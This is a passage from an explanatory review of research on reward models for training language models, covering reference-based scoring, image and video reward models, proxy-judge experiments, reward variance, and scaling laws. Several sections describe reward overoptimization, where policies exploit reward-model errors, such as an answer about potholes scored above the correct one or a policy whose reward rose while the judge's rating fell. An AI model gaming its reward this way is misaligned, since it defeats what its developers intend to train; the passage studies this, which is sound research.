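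A response can resemble another text without being good, so a second stage of training adds human judgments. Annotators ranked three responses to each of 150,000 prompts from best to worst. The best response became the reference, and the model learned to score the second-best above the worst. Using the reward model to train a policy later also requires a reference for every prompt, so Dou and colleagues had strong language models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 write these references.

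In one of their examples, the question is how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry", and the reference answer just states that there are three. A short, reworded correct answer scored −1.3, and a wrong answer scored −9.9. A response that spelled out the word, counted correctly and reached the right answer scored only −6.5, apparently because it looked less like the reference than the short answer did.

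The main test used 3,162 questions from RMB, with responses by a range of language models and GPT-4 as the main annotator. Dou and colleagues supplied the top-ranked response as the reference and checked whether each reward model preferred the second-ranked response to the third. They also built a test from real users' questions and had their annotators rank the responses. The table compares the smallest POLAR model with Skywork's 27B model, which did better on average without the reference than with it. The last column gives results for a much simpler method, which uses OpenAI's text embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) to pick the response more similar to the reference.

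| Type of question | POLAR, 1.8B | Skywork, 27B | Similarity to the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science and mathematics | 79.8% | 54.8% | 72.9% |
| Creative writing | 85.5% | 56.6% | 78.1% |
| Chat | 75.1% | 72.3% | 71.1% |
| Coding | 65.8% | 60.5% | 47.1% |
| Harmlessness | 74.2% | 75.9% | 66.1% |
| Average of all types | 74.0% | 72.4% | 65.5% |

A model with 1.8 billion parameters therefore did at least as well overall as one 15 times its size. Its average lead is only 1.6 points, and the margin of error is 1.9 points if the average covers all 3,162 questions and the two models differ on 30% of them. The largest gains come from small categories. Based on the published percentages, there could be as few as 84 science and mathematics pairs, so the 25-point lead there is probably real but could be much smaller or larger.

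The reference seems to explain a good deal of POLAR's success. In science and creative writing, where POLAR's lead was largest, scoring responses by simple similarity to the reference also beat the 27B model by about 20 points. (The similarity method's percentages do not fit the same totals, so it may have been scored on fewer pairs.) POLAR's models still did well on the preference tests without the first training stage, which also suggests that the reference helped. But POLAR was more accurate than the similarity method in most categories, and by 8.5 points on average, so it does add something beyond similarity.

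Adding the reference to the other reward models' prompts did not help them on average, probably because they had never learned to use one. The comparison therefore shows that a small model trained to use a reference can perform about as well as a large model without one, but not that a small model can replace a large one when both see the same information.

Within the POLAR family, larger models were better at telling policies apart but not much better at predicting preferences. The 7B model's preference accuracy was 81.0% on science and mathematics and 85.5% on creative writing, almost the same as the 1.8B model's, although it took nearly nine times as much compute to train. However, policies trained with the 7B model did better than those trained with the 1.8B model. In models with 50 million to 1 billion parameters, the loss on telling policies apart fell predictably with size, by about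 3% per doubling.

### Image and video reward models

Reward models for images and videos allow a clearer comparison of familiar and unfamiliar material. In *RewardDance*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained reward models with 1 to 26 billion parameters to compare two images made from the same prompt. The score is the probability the model assigns to the word "yes" when asked whether the second image is better than the first.

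They tested each size on 2,500 held-out pairs from the same source as the training data and on more than 4,000 unfamiliar pairs from ImageReward and HPS, two public collections of human choices between generated images. They also used each reward model to train two image generators, FLUX.1-dev and Seedream 3.0. People then checked whether the generators' pictures contained what the prompts described, and these checks produced a score out of 100.

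| Reward model | Familiar pairs | Unfamiliar pairs | Gap | FLUX.1-dev | Seedream 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 67.0 | 74.1 |
| 1B | 64.7% | 69.1% | −4.4 | 70.7 | 74.9 |
| 2B | 69.4% | 69.6% | −0.2 | 72.4 | 75.3 |
| 4B | 65.4% | 71.9% | −6.6 | 72.2 | 79.5 |
| 8B | 74.9% | 71.9% | +3.0 | 73.0 | 81.6 |
| 26B | 78.4% | 80.9% | −2.5 | 73.6 | 84.8 |

From the smallest to the largest model, accuracy rose by 13.7 points on familiar pairs and 11.8 on unfamiliar ones. That is two and a half to three points per doubling in size, much more than for text preferences. The increase is uneven on unfamiliar pairs, where the models with 1 to 8 billion parameters are within three points of each other, with no gain from 4B to 8B, but the 26B model is nine points better. Without the 26B model, size would have seemed hardly to matter outside the training data.

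The 4B model did four points worse than the 2B model on familiar pairs, a larger gap than sampling error would explain with 2,500 pairs. The 4B model might have done better in a different training run. The InternVL base models may also differ in more than size.

Accuracy improved with size on both familiar and unfamiliar pairs, so larger reward models had lower mismatch rates. The gap between the two accuracies shows no clear trend with size. It is negative for four of the five models, which means the unfamiliar pairs were easier. ImageReward and HPS predate both generators, so the test does not show how well a reward model judges images from the generator it is training.

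Wu and colleagues conclude that accuracy on unfamiliar pairs is the better guide to how well a reward model will train a generator, but their figures don't settle this. For Seedream, the correlation between the reward model's accuracy and the finished generator's score is 0.89 for unfamiliar pairs and 0.82 for familiar ones. For FLUX, it is 0.75 for unfamiliar pairs and 0.88 for familiar ones. With only five reward models, neither difference means much.

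How much a larger reward model helps also depends on the generator. Most of FLUX's improvement came with the 2B reward model, and moving to 26B added only 1.2 points. Seedream hardly improved with the 2B model and was still gaining at 26B. The scores of Seedream's pictures also remained more varied late in training with the 26B reward model, which the researchers take as a sign that the generator was not exploiting the reward model's errors. Varied scores suggest that the generator had not settled on one kind of picture, but they are not evidence that people would agree with the scores.

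Some qualities carry over to new generators much better than others. For *SoliReward*, Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025) had annotators mark single videos as pass or fail, because comparing two similar videos produced noisy labels. Five annotators agreed with each other 77% of the time on single videos and 55% of the time on pairs. The difference is smaller than it looks, because the published kappa values, 0.49 and 0.35, imply that guessing would have produced about 55% and 30% agreement. For training, the researchers paired passing videos with failing ones, often from different prompts.

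The reward model judged physical plausibility and deformed bodies or objects with 78.5% accuracy on familiar videos and 80.1% on videos from other companies' generators. Its accuracy in judging whether a video matched its prompt fell from 79.0% on familiar videos to 60.3% on the others. A developer who switched to a new generator could probably keep using the old labels for plausibility and deformities, but would need new ones for prompt matching.

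## Experiments with a model standing in for people: does size or accuracy improve training?

A reward model's accuracy on fixed pairs of responses does not show how good a policy it will train. Having people judge the trained policies is expensive, so many researchers use a reference model as the judge instead. In these experiments, larger reward models generally trained better policies, but more accurate ones often did not.

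### How a judge replaces people

Gao and colleagues introduced this design in 2022, using InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of a policy's responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They then trained smaller reward models on these labels, optimized a policy against each one, and tracked the 6-billion-parameter model's score during optimization.

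Scoring with the judge is so easy that researchers can check agreement on any response, including those of a badly overoptimized policy. If the labels always follow the judge's scores, they contain no noise. A reward model could therefore agree with them 100% of the time, unlike with human labels, and every mismatch is an error by the reward model.

However, a reward model that agrees with the judge may still disagree with people. Gao and colleagues print several answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", each picked by a reward model with only 12 million parameters. From 10 candidates it picked "A sponge", which is correct. From 100 it picked a sentence about tornadoes, and the judge's score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. A person would also have marked that answer down. But from 30,000 candidates the reward model picked a sentence about potholes, which the judge scored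 at 0.55, higher than the sponge.

We can put limits on how far the two kinds of agreement may differ. Suppose a reward model agrees with the judge on a share $A$ of pairs, and the judge agrees with people on a share $J$ of the same pairs. The reward model's agreement with people then lies between

$$A + J - 1 \quad \text{and} \quad 1 - |A - J|$$

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, one reward model agreed with the judge on 83% of pairs of stories, and the judge agreed with readers' votes on 79%. The reward model could therefore have agreed with the votes on 62% to 96% of pairs. If its disagreements with the judge were unrelated to the judge's disagreements with the votes, it would have agreed with the votes on 69%. Human writers wrote all of these stories, and the judge may agree with people less often about a trained policy's stories.

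### Larger reward models tolerate more optimization

Gao and colleagues kept the policy at 1.2 billion parameters and trained reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 comparisons each. With reinforcement learning, the judge's average score for the policy, counted from its starting value, followed the formula

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point. A higher $\alpha$ makes the score rise faster, and a higher $\beta$ makes it turn down sooner. The same $\alpha$ fitted reward models of every size, while $\beta$ was smaller for larger ones.

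The score peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, where it equals $\beta d$. For example, using invented values, if $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ falls from 0.5 to 0.4, the peak moves from a KL divergence of 7.4 to one of 20, and the peak score rises from 1.36 to 1.79. A policy can therefore be optimized further against a larger reward model before its score starts to fall, and the best policy obtained this way is better.

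The formula also suggests that, at a given distance, retraining helps less when the reward model is larger. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same from round to round, dividing a total distance $d$ into $k$ rounds with a fresh reward model each time adds $\beta d \ln k$ to the final score, and larger reward models have a smaller $\beta$. Gao and colleagues derived this result but did not test it.

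More comparisons helped too, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Gao and colleagues also suspected, and found weak evidence, that two reward models with the same held-out loss withstand optimization equally well, even if one is larger and the other was trained on more comparisons. If so, size matters only because it lowers that loss.

### Accuracy and the finished policy

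*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* tested how accuracy relates to training results by deliberately making reward models worse. The researchers trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on the same pairs, but flipped a different share of the labels for each. They then used each one to judge the other nine, which gave 90 combinations.

For each combination, they measured how much the judge's score rose when a policy trained on the reward model, and divided this by the rise when the policy trained directly on the judge. This share of the possible gain had a correlation with the reward model's accuracy of 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.64 for PPO.

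The researchers call this link weak. Accuracy accounts for 57% and 41% of the variation (the squared correlations), which is substantial, but equally accurate reward models could still train very different policies. The figures are also uncertain because the 90 combinations reuse the same ten reward models. For PPO with no KL penalty, the paper reports a rank correlation of 0.61 in one table and 0.48 in another.

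How strong should the link be? The researchers consider a simple case in which the reward model's score equals the judge's score plus random noise, and both are normally distributed. They solve it numerically, but for best-of-n sampling there is an exact answer. If the reward model agrees with the judge on a share $A$ of pairs, then

$$\text{share of the possible gain} = \sin\!\big(\pi (A - \tfrac{1}{2})\big)$$

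| Agreement with the judge | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| 60% | 31% |
| 70% | 59% |
| 80% | 81% |
| 90% | 95% |

In this simple case, where errors are random noise, even a reward model with a 40% mismatch rate would do some good, and more optimization would never do harm. Real errors are not random noise, and the results were different. When the judge was the reward model trained on unflipped labels, its score hardly fell however hard the researchers optimized. When the judge was the model trained with 15% of labels flipped, the score eventually fell for nearly every reward model, including some about as accurate as those in the first test. The kind of errors a reward model makes therefore matters, as well as the number.

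The researchers also measured accuracy on the policy's own responses, but this did not consistently predict the result better than accuracy on the original test responses, which came from various models. For PPO, the rank correlation was 0.65 with the policy's own responses and 0.61 with the original ones. For best-of-n sampling, it was 0.64 and 0.75, respectively.

This result may depend on the method. Flipping labels probably makes a reward model worse on every kind of response at once, so accuracy on one kind predicts accuracy on another well. That prediction can fail when reward models learn from different responses.

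### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* trained five reward models on the same prompts but varied the share of response pairs that came from the policy, Pythia-2.8B, from 0% to 100%. The remaining pairs came from UltraFeedback, where other models had written the responses. A public reward model called ArmoRM served as the judge.

The sixth reward model was perfectly accurate. The researchers made it from the judge by multiplying the judge's scores by 0.001 on half of the prompts, which kept every ranking but left hardly any separation between responses. Reward variance measures this separation as the variance of the scores a reward model gives to the policy's responses to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. The researchers first put all the reward models on the same overall scale.

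| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy, policy's own responses | Accuracy, other models' responses | Rank by policy's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% | 3rd |
| 75% from the policy | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% | 2nd |
| 50% from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% | 1st |
| 25% from the policy | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% | 4th |
| None from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% | 6th |
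| Perfectly accurate, low variance | 0.111 | 100% | 100% | 5th |
| The judge itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% | – |

The last column ranks the first six by how much the judge's score for the policy rose in the first of six training epochs. The paper does not list this order, but only one order fits the rank correlations it reports.

A simple example shows why the perfectly accurate model did so badly. A policy can give only two responses to each prompt, one better than the other, and starts out giving each half the time. In basic policy gradient training, each update changes the preference for a response in proportion to its probability times the amount by which its score exceeds the average. If the better response scores 1 and the worse one 0, this product is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. If they score 0.51 and 0.50, it is 0.5 × 0.005, or 0.0025. The policy learns to prefer the better response in both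 cases, but it learns 100 times more slowly in the second.

Suppose the first reward model ranks the responses in the wrong order on one prompt in five, while the second is always right. After about 66 updates with a step size of 0.1, the policy trained with the first model gives the better response 90% of the time on four prompts in five and 10% of the time on the rest, or 74% on average. The policy trained with the second model is still at 51%. With enough training, the second policy would approach 100% and the first would never get past 80%, but developers usually stop long before that.

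The researchers prove that the time needed to raise the policy's score by a given amount is at least proportional to one over the cube root of the reward variance. In the experiments, the slowdown from low variance was strong enough that training on one of the imperfect reward models raised the judge's score faster in the first couple of epochs than training on the judge itself. Over longer training, the judge's score stopped rising earlier with the imperfect reward models than with the judge, and could fall.

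It is less clear how often this matters in practice. The sixth reward model is artificial, and some training algorithms divide the scores for each prompt by their standard deviation, which would largely undo the shrinkage. Among the five ordinary reward models, variance and accuracy on the policy's own responses rise together, so the experiment does not show which of them helped.

The comparison of five reward models does show that accuracy on other models' responses can be a poor guide to how much a policy will gain from training. The rank correlation with the policy's gain was 0.6 for accuracy on the policy's own responses and −0.3 for accuracy on other models' responses. The reward model that had never seen the policy's responses scored highest of the five on UltraFeedback pairs but trained the worst policy. Five models are very few, but an agreement gap should reveal this kind of failure.

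That reward model's agreement gap was 17.5 points. In the table, the reward model trained entirely on the policy's own pairs reached 66.0% on new pairs, 7.3 points more than the model trained on none of the policy's pairs. Unfamiliar responses therefore account for roughly 7 points of the gap. The other 10 or so probably arise because two responses from one policy are harder to rank than two from different models.

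In a second experiment, the researchers used four public reward models to train several policies from the Pythia and Llama families, and the best reward model depended on the policy. One reward model had the highest reward variance for every policy, and its own scores rose fastest during training. The judge's scores did not rise to match because that reward model was inaccurate.

### Larger reward models and better stories

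*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, from October 2026, tests size more thoroughly, using creative writing. To make the judge, the researchers trained Qwen3-32B on 21,000 pairs of stories from Reddit, treating the story with more votes as the better one. The judge then labeled about 21,800 more pairs, which the researchers used to train generative reward models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. They trained two versions of each size, one that gives only a verdict and one that reasons in writing first.

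The researchers then used these reward models to train policies with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters through online DPO. At each step, the policy wrote two new stories for each prompt and the reward model picked the better one. The reward model compared the stories in both orders, and the training program dropped the pair if the choice changed. The judge compared stories from snapshots of the policies, and the researchers converted its choices into ratings like those in chess. If one policy leads another by 100 points, the judge is expected to prefer its story 64% of the time.

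Using a reward model larger than the policy still improved training. A 4-billion-parameter (4B) policy trained with reward models that give only a verdict scored a rating of 1,467 with the 4B reward model, 1,513 with the 8B one and 1,630 with the 14B one, averaged over each run's five best snapshots. At these ratings, the judge would prefer a story from the policy trained with the 14B reward model to one from the policy trained with the 4B model about 72% of the time.

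According to the researchers' fit across all sizes, the trained policy's rating rises by 136 points each time a verdict-only reward model doubles in size. From 4B to 14B the gain was only about 90 points per doubling, so most of the benefit may come at smaller sizes. For reward models that reason first, the fit gives 116 points per doubling, but the trend was less regular, and the 8B model trained a better policy (rated 1,488) than the 14B model (1,437).

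A larger policy also helped. With verdict-only reward models, an 8B policy trained by a 4B reward model was rated 1,645, while a 4B policy trained by an 8B reward model was rated 1,513. With reward models that reason first, the 8B policy was rated lower than the 4B policy, at 1,402 compared with 1,488.

These gains are large, but they were measured using the judge model's ratings rather than people's. All the models came from the Qwen3 family and, as in Anthropic's test of robustness, the larger reward models may share more of the judge's preferences because they are closer to it in size. The ratings also do not give a mismatch rate on the policies' stories, because the researchers could not reliably match the two models' verdicts on individual stories from the saved records.

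### More accurate reward models that trained worse policies

At every size, the reward models that reason before giving a verdict agreed with the judge on human-written stories more often than the verdict-only models did. However, training with the verdict-only models led to a higher peak rating in seven of eight matched settings.

| Policy | Reward model | Lead of the verdict-only version | 95% interval | Implied win rate |
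|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 | 45% |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 | 66% |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 | 56% |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 | 70% |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 | 69% |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 | 56% |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 | 82% |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 | 85% |

In five settings the interval lies entirely above zero, but the intervals cover only uncertainty in the judge's comparisons. Each version was trained once in each setting, and a second run might have given a different result.

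The researchers also saved a 4B reward model at seven points while it was learning to reason. Its accuracy rose from 59.7% to 82.3%, but the version with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than the final, most accurate version.

Overoptimization is one likely reason. In one run, a 4B policy was trained with a 4B reward model that reasons before giving a verdict. Between steps 320 and 460, the policy's rating from the reward model rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while its rating from the judge fell from 803 to 502. (These ratings come from a separate set of comparisons, so they are not on the same scale as those above.) On average, policies trained with reasoning reward models ended 130 points below their peak, compared with 60 points for those trained with verdict-only models.

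The reasoning reward models' worse results in training could come from reasoning itself or from how the models learned, because the verdict-only versions learned by imitating the judge's labels, while the reasoning versions learned by reinforcement learning. The judge also gives only a verdict, so if training a model to answer directly encourages certain preferences, the verdict-only reward models may have shared them with the judge.

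To check for this, the researchers had a different judge, Qwen3-235B, compare 80 pairs of stories from the best snapshots of 4B policies. It preferred the story from the policy trained with the verdict-only reward model in 42 pairs (52.5%, with a 95% interval of 42% to 63%). It preferred that story in 17 of the 40 pairs with 4B reward models and in 25 of the 40 with 14B reward models.

The researchers call this inconclusive, but the first judge's ratings, taken at face value, imply that the verdict-only side should have won about 75% of these comparisons, which is well outside the interval. Those ratings are uncertain, and using the first judge to pick the snapshots tends to inflate its figures. Even so, the advantage was much smaller, if there was any, under the second judge.

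The ratings are also doubtful because the judge compares stories one pair at a time, so it may not penalize repetition across stories. A person reading several of them probably would. At its peak, a 4B policy trained with a 4B verdict-only reward model began 94% of its stories with the same line. Nobody collected human labels on the policies' stories, so the experiment is weak evidence about which policies people would prefer. It is still good evidence that accuracy on fixed pairs can be a poor guide to training results.

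### Size and the number of comparisons

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, from September 2026, asks how much a policy can gain from a given number of comparisons. According to its formula, the highest achievable gain in the judge's score grows roughly in proportion to

$$\sqrt{\min\{\ln M,\ K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and $K$ is the KL divergence that the policy may reach.

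The reasoning treats training as a search for the best response. If response quality is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, the best of $m$ responses is better than average by about $\sigma\sqrt{2 \ln m}$. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, so even with perfect use of the data, the policy can do no better than pick the best of those. A limit on KL divergence also restricts the search, because a policy with divergence $K$ can in effect pick the best of about $e^K$ responses. The smaller of $2M$ and $e^K$ sets the limit. If $K$ grows well beyond $\ln M$, the policy has already gained all it can from the comparisons, and overoptimization becomes a risk.

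To test the dependence on $M$, the researchers used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge and trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. Each reward model then picked the best of up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. The researchers varied the number of responses and recorded the highest average score the judge gave to the picks.

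The formula explained 99.2% of the variation in results for the 0.6B reward model, 98.9% for the 1.7B and 97.2% for the 4B. It implies steeply diminishing returns from more comparisons. If it holds beyond the range tested, repeating the improvement seen from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would take about 1.2 billion.

That projection depends heavily on the choice of curve. A curve based on $\ln M$ without the square root explained almost as much of the variation for the 0.6B model (99.0%), but it implies that only 150 million comparisons would be needed. The researchers increased $M$ by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the reward model datasets ranged from two prompts to 1,000. Some of the improvement may therefore come from more varied prompts.

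Reward model size does not appear in the formula, so it can affect only the height and steepness of the curve fitted for each size. The paper's full version of the limit replaces $M$ with $pM$, where $p$ is a rough measure of how well comparisons on one prompt carry over to another. If a larger reward model generalizes better between prompts, $p$ would be higher, which has the same effect in the formula as more comparisons. The results mainly support the general shape of the curve, and the researchers draw no conclusion about whether larger reward models reach higher scores.

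The researchers also tried noisy labels, drawn at random with the probabilities that the Bradley–Terry model gives for the judge's scores. Of the 300,000 labels, 33.6% differed from the judge's actual preference. Even a reward model that matched the judge perfectly would therefore disagree with 33.6% of the labels, which is in the range found for real reward models and people. The same curve still explained 95% to 96% of the variation for the two smaller reward models. This suggests that a reward model can still improve with more comparisons despite a high mismatch rate with individual labels, provided the label errors are random. Human errors such as a preference for long answers are not random, and the researchers leave tests with human preferences and with full policy training to future work.

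### When the correct answers are known

Math problems with an answer key can be graded without relying on a judge's taste. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, from November 2026, a 27-billion-parameter language model estimated the probability that a solution's final answer was correct, without seeing the key. The researchers adjusted these estimates using 1,024 labeled solutions by other models, then kept the model and the adjustment fixed while training a 1.7-billion-parameter policy. They also tested an ordinary version of the same language model, with the same prompt and adjustment but without the special training for this kind of decision.

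They used the answer key to check all 25,600 solutions that each policy wrote during training. The table shows how often a correct solution scored higher than an incorrect one, and how many problems the finished policy solved on MATH500, a separate test.

| Reward | Correct solution ranked above incorrect one | Finished policy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 72.2% |
| Random | – | 72.8% |
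| Ordinary version | 94.3% | 75.5% |
| Calibrated version | 95.6% | 76.8% |
| Answer key | 100% | 76.9% |

The random reward hardly helped, so the improvement came from what the rewards measured, not from training alone. The policy trained with the calibrated version did as well as the one trained with the answer key, within a margin of error of less than two points. The calibrated version's 1.3-point lead over the ordinary version could be due to chance.

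The rankings in the table make both reward models look better than they are, because they compare solutions to different problems. A reward model can do well on such comparisons by recognizing which problems are easy, but training depends on how it ranks solutions to the same problem. When only one of the policy's eight solutions to a problem was correct, the calibrated version ranked it highest 59.3% of the time and the ordinary version 52.3%, compared with 12.5% by chance.

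This advantage had little chance to affect training, because a more accurate reward model can improve a policy only where the policy's responses differ in quality. For 57% of problems, the eight solutions were all correct or all incorrect.

In another run, the researchers trained only on problems that the starting policy had solved at most three times in eight tries. On these problems, the calibrated version ranked a correct solution above an incorrect one 89% of the time, a mismatch rate of 11%, compared with 4.4% on the full set. It was also overconfident, with an average estimate of 28% when 17% of solutions were correct. The policy trained with it scored 74.1% on MATH500, and one trained on the same problems with the answer key scored 75.3%, a difference that chance could explain.

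The mismatch was probably higher because the problems were harder to judge, not because the policy drifted. The reward model judged 9 to 10% of incorrect solutions to be correct throughout this run, so the policy did not learn to fool it more often. But the run lasted only 50 steps, and the reward model was about 15 times the size of the policy. A policy closer to the reward model in ability, trained for longer, might find errors in the reward model that this one did not.
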